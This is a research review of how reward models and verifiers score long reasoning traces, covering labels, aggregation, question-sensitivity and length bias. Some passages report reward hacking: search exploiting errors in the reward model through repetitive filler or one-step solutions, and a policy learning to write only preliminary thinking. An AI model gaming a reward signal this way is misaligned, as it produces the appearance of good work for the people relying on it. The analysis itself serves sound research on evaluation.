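# What reward models respond to when they score long reasoning

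## What does a reward model compute when it scores a trace?

A reward model is a trained neural network that takes in a question and a response and returns a score. Developers of large language models use it in place of human graders because training and testing produce more responses than people can read. In reasoning tasks, the response is a trace, which is the written working that a language model produces on the way to its answer. A step is one unit of a trace, usually a line or a paragraph, that can receive its own score. The language model that writes the traces is called the policy.

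Reward models for chat usually learn from people's choices between two responses. For reasoning, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a different and more common aim, which is to estimate the probability that a response is correct given the question. The ideal score for the first k steps of an unfinished response is likewise the probability that those steps are correct. A real reward model only approximates this ideal from labelled examples, and what it approximates depends a good deal on what the labels meant.

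### Outcome models, process models and generative verifiers

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole trace. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman et al. (2023) at OpenAI sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems, compared each final answer with the known one, and trained a network to predict whether they matched. The network made a prediction at every token (a word or fragment of a word), but at test time the team used only the prediction at the last token. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but they mark a solution as correct even when wrong reasoning leads to the right answer.

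A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step. It can score every step in one pass over the trace because the network processes text from left to right and makes a prediction at every position. The score at step 3 therefore depends only on the question and steps 1 to 3.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, set out a common way to turn that prediction into a number. At each position a language model produces a list of raw values, the logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. The PRM uses two of them: the logit of a token that stands for "correct", such as a plus sign, and the logit of a token that stands for "incorrect", such as a minus sign. With l₊ and l₋ for these two logits, the score at step j is

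score(j) = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

The score always lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the difference between the logits. Equal logits give 0.5, a lead of 2.2 for the "correct" token gives 0.90, and a deficit of 0.85 gives 0.30. Training fits these scores to labels, but the formula doesn't guarantee that nine in ten steps with a score of 0.9 are correct. Lightman and colleagues found that their largest PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the probability of a negative label exceeded 20%.

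Some PRMs replace the two tokens with a small classification layer on top of the network. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes the network's internal state at the blank line after each step and converts it into the probability that the trace contains an error by that point. A high score is therefore a bad sign in this model, so anyone comparing PRMs has to check whether each one gives high scores to good or bad reasoning.

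A generative verifier is a language model that can write a critique before giving its verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. The simplest version answers immediately, while a fuller version first writes a step-by-step check. The fuller version's score is the average probability of "Yes" over several independently sampled checks, 32 by default.

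The paper's best-known example is a word problem about a man who swaps cable television for streaming services. Two of the services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. The solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the pair at $8. A conventional reward model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote a critique that calculated the pair's price from $20, and its averaged score was 0.0015. The result was less decisive on an algebra problem harder than anything in the training data, where the conventional model scored a wrong solution 0.827 and the verifier scored it 0.438. Across GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using the verifier to pick answers raised the share that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. The verifier takes more computation because it writes dozens of critiques for each trace, while a conventional model needs one pass.

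### What people use the scores for

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N traces for a question and keeps the one with the highest score. For each of 500 held-out competition problems, Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions and used a PRM to choose one, which was correct 78.2% of the time. On fresh exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics, with 100 samples per question, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM's choices and 61.3% for a majority vote over final answers.

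A PRM can also steer a solution while the policy is still writing it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests this with beam search. The policy writes, say, 16 candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best four. The policy then writes four continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end. In a variant called lookahead search, the policy writes a few steps further before the PRM scores the current one. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few samples but often fell behind it with many. Lookahead search, the most powerful optimiser of the three, generally did worst for the same amount of compute. Snell and colleagues attribute this to search exploiting mistakes in the PRM. Some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long.

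In reinforcement learning, the policy writes traces, the scores serve as rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring traces more likely. An ORM supplies one reward at the end, while a PRM can supply one after every step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the outcome reward and to 84.1% with step rewards. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with the outcome reward and to 33.0% with step rewards.

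Best-of-N selection uses the score only to choose among traces that the policy would have written anyway. Training the policy on the score with reinforcement learning can shift it towards traces that were rare or absent before, including ones unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

When training models on mathematics and code, developers now commonly use a verifiable reward instead of a learned reward model. A verifiable reward is a fixed check, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running a test suite. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives three reasons: the check takes almost no compute, returns the same result every time, and is unaffected by flattery. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model this way and listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

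Learned scores are still used where no such check exists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the two kinds of reward as complements and keeps the learned kind for subjective or context-dependent tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent shift toward rubrics for open-ended work, where a language model grades a response against a list of explicit criteria, one by one. Rubrics still require trusting the grader, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that they remain proxies for what people want. As an intermediate approach, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains policies outside mathematics and code with generative verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer.

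PRMs are still used to choose among answers at test time, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists with reinforcement learning as one of their two main uses. They are now also used in systems that search documents before answering and in agents that act in several steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers estimate this from the outcome. Most experiments on reward models use mathematics because labels are easy to get there, but it is also the area where training least needs a learned reward model.

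### Where the labels come from

A PRM needs a label for every step, and people are the most trusted source. For PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution to compare with. The team mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, because these would correct it most. Only 13.2% of the solutions from the main phase ended in the right answer. The full dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

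Human labels are expensive, and Wang and colleagues replaced them with Monte Carlo estimates. Take a trace up to step j. Have a language model, the completer, finish it several times from that point (eight times in their work), and check how often the final answer is right. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

soft label(j) = (continuations from step j that reach the right answer) / (all continuations from step j)

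The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations from a step succeed, the step's soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1. The method requires a known final answer but no human reader. However, a completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step or fail from a right one.

The third source is a model judge, a language model instructed to mark each step. Its reliability depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a PRM for a document-searching system on labels from the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ. The researchers checked 50 traces by hand and agreed with 84% of QwQ's step labels. A stronger model, used as a second auditor, agreed closely with QwQ on steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), but little more than chance would produce on intermediate reasoning steps (0.12).

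Proof checkers offer a stricter alternative. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a line in the formal language Lean and marks the step correct if the software accepts the line. Even then, a mathematically sound step can be marked incorrect. In one of the paper's examples, this happens because the Lean line names a library result in a form that the installed version does not recognise.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares human, judge and Monte Carlo labels. The team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each and tested them on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. The PRM trained on 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5 out of 100. With 860,000 samples, judge labels gave 46.5 and Monte Carlo labels 40.1. In best-of-8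 selection the order reversed, with 65.9% for Monte Carlo, 65.3% for judge and 64.9% for human labels, all slightly below the 66.2% of a majority vote. The best-of-8 gaps are small, but a PRM can be clearly worse at finding errors and no worse at picking right answers, so a best-of-N result alone is weak evidence of whether a PRM has learned to check steps.

### Eventual success and freedom from error

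Part of the explanation is that the labels do not all describe the same thing. The target for a step score can be the probability that the trace, continued from that step, will reach the right final answer, or it can be whether the trace so far is free of errors. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction early, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

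Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance that a particular completer will reach the right answer from a given point in a trace, while human labels like those in PRM800K are much closer to recording whether the trace contains an error so far. Suppose a trace drops a minus sign in step 2, and the completer repairs the slip in seven of eight continuations. The estimated chance of success is 0.875, even though the trace contains an error. If another trace opens with a true identity that leads nowhere, and only one continuation in eight recovers, the estimate is 0.125, even though the trace contains no error. These estimates depend on the completer, since a stronger one would rescue more bad starts.

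The two targets also change differently as a trace continues. The chance of success can fall and rise again, but "no error so far" can only switch once, from true to false. Jia and colleagues state the reason formally: any extension of a trace that contains an error also contains that error. A PRM that learned this target perfectly would therefore never raise its score after an error, even if the next step corrected it.

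Other labelling schemes fit neither description exactly. *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, counts a step as good if it corrects an earlier mistake, so its labels describe the step more than the trace up to that point. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Two PRMs can therefore score the same step differently even when each matches the labels it was trained on.

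A reward model trained to predict one target can end up predicting another. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM only on final answers, but its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels. They suspected that this might be specific to GSM8K.

### From step scores to a trace score

Best-of-N needs one number per trace, so a PRM's step scores have to be combined. Four common ways are to take the last score, the minimum, the mean or the product. Consider a trace A with step scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and a trace B whose four steps all score 0.6.

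| Rule | Trace A (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7) | Trace B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.7 | 0.6 | A |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.6 | B |
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.6 | A |
| Product | 0.151 | 0.130 | A |

The PRM's output is the same in every row, but taking the minimum reverses the choice. The product is the probability that every step is correct, provided each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones were. It penalizes long traces, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge: at 0.95 per step, ten steps give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. The mean can hide one bad step among many easy ones, since nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.82. The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step.

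Which rule makes sense depends on what the scores estimate. In trace A the score falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.7. If the scores estimate the chance of eventual success, this is an ordinary recovery, and the last score already accounts for the earlier steps. If they estimate the chance that there has been no error so far, the rise is hard to justify unless step 4 showed that step 3 was right after all. The Qwen team's experiments fit this reasoning. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. Snell and colleagues, who trained on Monte Carlo labels, also chose the last score.

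The choice of rule often makes little practical difference. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports averages of 40.7% for the last score and 40.6% for the product with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Two rules can also give the same score. In four open PRMs that the Qwen team examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses, and in those responses the minimum is the last score.

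Some systems combine scores across traces in a weighted vote. Snell and colleagues sum the scores of all traces that share a final answer and pick the answer with the largest total. Three traces that score 0.4 each, for a total of 1.2, therefore beat a single trace with a different answer that scores 0.9.

### Three meanings of "what the model attends to"

Researchers often ask what a reward model attends to or responds to. This question can mean three things, each requiring different experiments.

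A reward model's computation can be described by which changes to its input change the score. Researchers test this by editing only one part of the input and comparing the scores before and after. Xu and colleagues deleted the question, replaced its numbers or cut half of the steps, and recorded the absolute change in score. Zheng and colleagues padded steps by duplicating or rewording them. This kind of edit is label-preserving, meaning it doesn't affect whether the trace is correct, so an ideal score would stay the same. An edit that makes a correct trace wrong should lower the score. The method's weakness is that an edited trace may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the score may change only because the trace is unfamiliar.

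The question can also be about which internal features the score depends on. The network computes many thousands of intermediate values, called activations. A linear probe is a simple model that tries to predict some property of the trace from these activations, such as whether a step contains an error. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a small number of active features that people then try to interpret. Success with either method shows that the information is present in the network, but to show that the score depends on it, someone has to alter the activations and measure how the score changes.

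Finally, it can mean what a policy learns to write when trained to maximise the score. Nobody picks the edits in advance, so training may turn up something no experimenter thought to try. For example, when Cheng and colleagues trained a policy on summed step scores, it learned to write preliminary thinking and no solution, a case of reward hacking. Conversely, an edit may raise the score in an experiment but play no part in training because the policy hardly ever writes that way.

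Attention weights are coefficients inside the network that set how much each position draws on earlier positions. Each layer contains many parallel units, and each unit has its own weights. Later layers can amplify, cancel or leave unused what a position has drawn in, so a large weight on a position doesn't show that the score depends on it. A reward model may place heavy attention weights on the words of the question and still return almost the same score after someone deletes the question.

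## Do reward models use the question, and do they notice wrong reasoning?

A reward model is meant to score a trace as an answer to a particular question. If a trace gets much the same score whatever the question, the model may only be recognising writing that looks like competent mathematics. Xu and colleagues concluded that open reward models come close to this, and that their scores track whether a trace is coherent more than whether it solves the problem.

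The experiments covered two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an ORM and a PRM from an open project called RLHFlow. The RLHFlow models each have 8 billion parameters and build on Meta's Llama 3.1. All four scored traces from Qwen and Llama policies working on five sets of mathematics problems, from the grade-school questions of GSM8K to the competition problems of OlympiadBench. For the PRMs, the score of a trace was that of its last step.

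### Removing, swapping and altering the question

The team sampled 32 traces per question from a small Qwen policy, scored them with the smaller Skywork PRM, then edited the input and scored them again. Four edits removed part of the input: the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or every step, leaving only the boxed final answer. Two more edits changed the question, either by replacing it with another trace's question or by replacing its numbers with random ones.

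Removing the question changed the scores least. Removing the last half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half, and leaving only the answer changed them most. Swapping the question had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had a larger one, especially on GSM8K.

A good reward model ought to show some of these changes. A trace without its last half usually has no answer, and a bare answer has no reasoning to check, so a large change after either edit isn't a fault. The measure also ignores whether scores rise or fall. If removing the question lowered every score by 0.2, best-of-N would still choose the same traces, but changes of 0.02 in opposite directions could reverse a close choice.

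Xu and colleagues therefore also ranked 4 to 32 traces per question by score, before and after each edit. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Removing the question changed the order least, and changed it even less when there were more traces. Removing the first half of the steps changed the order much more, and swapping the question also changed it noticeably.

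The table gives the average best-of-N accuracy, in percent, on four of the problem sets. The Skywork models chose among traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and the Llama models chose among traces from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama policy.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama ORM, N = 8 | Llama PRM, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
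| Question and full trace | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(For the larger Skywork model, the paper prints averages of 64.5 with the last half removed and 64.7 with the question swapped. The four scores in those rows average 65.5 and 64.5, which are the figures above.)

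The drop from 66.5 to 66.1 is about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection had added. Differences this small are noisy. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smaller Skywork model did slightly better without the question, with 86.0% against 85.4%, a difference of three problems. The Llama columns are more informative because selection raised accuracy by more, 10.4 points with the ORM and 8.2 with the PRM. Leaving out the question removed roughly a quarter of each gain. Xu and colleagues call this loss minor.

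When the question was swapped, both Llama models did worse than no selection. A reward model that ignored the question would have picked the same traces whichever question it saw. The paper's own table therefore rules out the claim that reward models literally ignore the question, at least for these models.

### Eight edits to the same traces

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, repeated the exercise with more kinds of edit and one stronger PRM. They had GPT-4o edit traces from ProcessBench and check that each edit worked as intended. They inspected pairs by hand when the score moved by more than 0.5. The resulting benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, contains thousands of edited pairs.

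They tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, the Skywork model and the Qwen team's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used the last step score for Skywork, which estimates the chance of eventual success, and the lowest step score for Qwen, which is meant to detect the first error. The table gives the mean change in score.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steps made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
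| Steps made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sentence order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted into a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The first four edits are label-preserving, and none of them changed either PRM's scores much, including the two that changed a trace's length. Tiwari and colleagues conclude, partly from experiments in which they trained policies on the scores, that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. The table alone doesn't support this for the Qwen PRM, because a model that only measured fluency would not take off 0.85 for changed numbers and 0.01 for new wording.

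The description fits Skywork better, since inserting an assumption lowered a trace's score by only 0.15 on average. Even so, the small drop may be justified. In the paper's example, a sentence added to the first step of a remainder problem assumes without basis that two numbers both exceed 20. If the later steps still reach the right answer, a PRM that estimates the chance of success can reasonably keep its score high, while one that detects the first error should not. Skywork's scores may also have dropped less because they started lower, but a table of changes doesn't show the starting scores.

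The paper's text and table give conflicting results for swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with score changes clustered around −0.8, while Qwen mostly leaves the score high. In the table, however, Qwen's average drop is larger, at 0.32 against Skywork's 0.20. Skywork's reported standard deviation of 0.25 is also hard to reconcile with a cluster at −0.8. It is therefore unclear which PRM is better at catching a mismatched question. On either account, the Qwen PRM misses many mismatches, because its scores fell by 0.85 when the numbers changed and so could have dropped much more than 0.32 here.

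The paper is similarly inconsistent about inserted assumptions. According to one figure caption, Qwen misses them, but the table shows a mean drop of 0.78. The main text reports that some traces lose a full point and others lose almost nothing. If every trace did one or the other, Qwen would have caught 78% of the insertions and missed 22%.

### What a small change after removal means

A reward model may use the question even if removing it hardly changes the model's scores, because a trace often restates the question. One PRM-BiasBench problem says that Jeff's work is 3 miles away and that he walks there and back five times a week. The trace begins, "First, Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back." A reader could reconstruct most of the problem from the whole trace.

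The point can be put more exactly. Write the ideal score of a trace t for a question q as P(correct | q, t). Without the question, the best possible score is an average over all the questions that might have prompted the trace:

score without the question = Σ P(q | t) × P(correct | q, t), summed over q

If the trace leaves only one plausible question, the sum has one term and equals the original score, so even a perfect reward model's score would not change when the question is removed. Changing the problem to 8 miles and seven times a week, but not changing the trace, would make the trace wrong, and a perfect model's score would drop to nearly 0. Good use of the question would therefore produce a small change after removal and a large one after new numbers. A model that ignored the question would show no change in either case.

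The results for swapped questions are harder to explain. Both studies found that swapping the question moved the scores less than changing the numbers, even though a trace about Jeff's walk is at least as wrong for a problem about rope lengths as for one about an 8-mile walk. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that policies often miscopy a number but seldom answer a completely different problem, so PRM training data contains many examples of the first mistake and few of the second. PRMs would then learn to check that details match, but not that the trace answers the question.

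The best evidence that a PRM can score steps while barely using the question comes from a study of medical reasoning. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on reasoning traces, half of which contained errors that language models had inserted and physicians had reviewed. They then replaced each test question with another of similar length from the same source and left the traces unchanged. Across 113,610 steps, the scores before and after the swap correlated at 0.939, and 96.68% of the PRM's verdicts stayed the same.

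Some verdicts should have stayed the same, because a general medical fact is true for any patient and a wrong step will usually still be wrong. But a step that relies on one patient's blood results has no basis when the question describes someone else. Unless such steps are rare in the data, the PRM accepted most of them.

The same team trained a simple classifier on the words of single steps, without the question or the neighbouring steps. It separated correct from erroneous steps with an AUROC of 75.2, where 50 is chance, even after the team matched the steps for length and position. The wording of correct and erroneous steps evidently differs, and a PRM could learn those differences without using the question. The experiment doesn't establish that this PRM did so.

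Reward models for chat give a different result. *Poolwise* (2026) paired responses with their original prompts and with prompts borrowed from elsewhere. The original prompt scored higher than the borrowed ones 94% to 97% of the time. Some prompts might raise the score of any reply, so the paper also replaced the response with a fixed reply. The original prompt then beat randomly borrowed ones only at the rate of chance, about 20%. But a random prompt in chat is usually about another subject, so the mismatch is easy to spot. It is harder to tell whether a reasoning trace solves the given problem or a closely related one.

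A decisive test for mathematics would use pairs of questions that share their facts and differ in what they ask. Question A could ask how far Jeff walks in a week, and question B how far he walks in a day. Trace a calculates 3 + 3 = 6 and 6 × 5 = 30 and answers 30. Trace b calculates 3 + 3 = 6 and answers 6. All the arithmetic is right in both traces, so only the question determines which answer is correct. The experimenter would score all four combinations and compute

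D = s(A, a) + s(B, b) − s(A, b) − s(B, a)

where s is the difference between the PRM's "correct" and "incorrect" logits. If the score depends only on the trace, D is exactly 0. It is also 0 if a question merely raises or lowers the scores of all traces by the same amount. D is positive when the PRM favours the traces that match their questions. Since a question is always present, it doesn't matter how much of it the trace restates. The test would need many such pairs, with labels that people have checked, and it should include generative verifiers as well as conventional PRMs.

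### How often verifiers find the first error

A reward model might make poor use of the question and still be good at spotting false steps. ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, measures this directly. Some of its solutions contain no error, and a model has to recognise those too. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the benchmark combines the accuracies on the two kinds of solution:

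F1 = 2 × (accuracy on wrong solutions) × (accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)

A model that accepts every solution gets an F1 of 0 because it never finds an error. On the OlympiadBench part of the test, the general-purpose model Llama-3.3-70B accepted 94.1% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 31.0% of the wrong ones, for an F1 of 46.7.

Those figures come from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison. The paper's own model is a generative PRM that judges each step after reading the earlier steps, its verdicts on them, and the later steps. The 14-billion-parameter version located 62% to 73% of first errors and accepted 77% to 93% of correct solutions, depending on problem difficulty.

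Most ProcessBench problems have short final answers, and most of its solutions come from weaker models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling their 1,860 steps. The table compares F1 scores for finding the first error on the two benchmarks. The ProcessBench score for the smaller Qwen PRM is from a rerun by Zheng and colleagues.

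| Model | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 7B | PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| GPRM-14B | generative PRM | 75.8 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted model | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | prompted model | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| o1-mini | prompted reasoning model | 87.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B | prompted reasoning model | – | 60.6 |
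| GPT-5 | prompted reasoning model | – | 69.7 |

The best PRMs clearly do more than reward fluent text, at least on problems like those in ProcessBench. But the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, which both teams used in the editing experiments, is weak at finding errors. The table shows that it located the first error in only 17.9% of wrong solutions to OlympiadBench problems, and the RLHFlow PRM that Xu and colleagues tested located it in 10.1%. The results of those experiments may not hold for stronger verifiers.

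Specialised PRMs have improved little since early 2025. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), the Qwen PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench score, although the paper's new method beat it on the MATH problems. GPRM-14B also scores well below o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

The larger Qwen PRM scored less than half as high on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues attribute the low scores on Hard2Verify mainly to weaker verifiers marking nearly every step as correct. Its labels are also stricter than ProcessBench's, since a step also counts as wrong if it relies on a result without properly justifying it.

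*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same lenience in generative verifiers. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B accepted 94.0% of the correct solutions in Hard2Verify but located the first error in only 12.8% of the wrong ones. A prompt that told it to be more critical raised the share of first errors it located to 18.0% but lowered its acceptance of correct solutions to 78.6%. A majority vote over eight sampled checks brought acceptance back up to 92.1%, but the share of first errors located only reached 18.8%.

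A model could write a critique without checking the solution. In critiques that missed an error, the researchers often found that the model had repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. For example, Qwen3-8B accepted a ProcessBench solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the newest Hard2Verify figures in *Reasoning Jury*, published in August. They scored the verdict on every step, which is an easier task than locating the first error, so their numbers aren't comparable with those in the table. GPT-5.4 reached 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73.7. When Opus flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it missed more than a third of the bad steps. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as the 85.8 that Pandit and colleagues reported for GPT-5.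 The best conventional PRM they tested scored 60.3 on this task.

Combining several verdicts helped more here than it did for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues ran three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b and merged their findings, either in one pass or after a debate. The combined system beat individual Claude and Gemini models by up to 12 points and cost 8% to 16% as much as running Opus.

Studies of whole proofs support the same conclusion. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models had more trouble rejecting invalid proofs than accepting valid ones, and they sometimes reached the right verdict for wrong or incomplete reasons. A benchmark that records only the verdict therefore overstates how well they verify proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier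 models on competition proofs, but up to 25% less consistent. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of the gap comes from the prompts.

Reward models' skill at finding errors in mathematics carries over only partly to other subjects. On the medical traces in *MedPRMBench*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 31.7% of erroneous steps, compared with 75.7% for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on medical data. Transfer from medicine to mathematics was better. The medical PRM scored 55.3 on ProcessBench with no PRM training on mathematics, while the same network scored at most 10.8 before the medical training.

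PRMs also do better on some kinds of error than others. *PRMBench* (2025) tests PRMs on solutions with different kinds of inserted error and combines their performance on correct and erroneous steps into one score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 71.8 on statements that contradict established facts, but 57.6 on missing conditions and 55.1 on circular arguments. The medical PRM had a similar weakness. It caught 97.5% of numerical errors but 53.4% of steps with a missing prerequisite, such as ordering a scan with contrast dye without checking the patient's kidney function. Each sentence in such a step may be true, so the PRM has to work out what the problem required and check whether the trace left it out.

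## Do longer or more formatted answers score higher?

When a reward model can't fully check an answer, its score may depend partly on features that are easier to detect, such as length. Length bias is a tendency to score longer text higher even when its content is no better. Researchers first studied it closely in reward models for chat.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained outcome reward models on three sets of paired responses, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, then used each model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy with reinforcement learning. For WebGPT, people compared answers to open questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply in each conversation.

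| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward model's accuracy on pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare eight responses to the same prompt. For the last row, the team grouped responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT the reward hardly rose within bins, so almost all of the gain came from longer responses.

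The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the original one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain these results, because the longest of eight responses from the original policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, despite being longer than the length-trained policy's responses. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for straying from the original policy discouraged repetition and led to more descriptive answers.

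Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation between length and score on WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. It worked better to add pairs in which the worse response to a prompt was labeled better than a good response to a different prompt. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, so training the model to match responses to prompts also made its scores less dependent on length.

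### Paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested newer outcome reward models on five response features, including length. They counted each response's characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and calculated the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. For each feature, they then split the response pairs in RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by whether the better response had more or less of it. The table gives accuracy in percent on the two groups.

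| Feature | GRM, 2B: more / less | FsfairX, 7B: more / less | INF, 70B: more / less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.9 / 89.3 | 95.1 / 77.9 | 96.7 / 95.7 |
| Paragraph breaks | 92.8 / 90.7 | 93.2 / 75.6 | 97.8 / 93.9 |
| Word overlap | 92.2 / 89.9 | 79.5 / 82.5 | 97.4 / 95.7 |
| Exclamation marks | 94.3 / 85.6 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 97.9 / 90.7 |
| Bold type | 94.0 / 100.0 | 94.0 / 66.7 | 98.0 / 66.7 |

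FsfairX was 17 points less accurate when the better response was shorter, while GRM showed almost no gap. Exclamation marks made a clear difference to the accuracy of all three models. The figures for bold type are unreliable, since scores of exactly two thirds or 100% suggest the second group had only a few pairs. The two groups also contain different questions, so some of the gaps may reflect how difficult the questions were.

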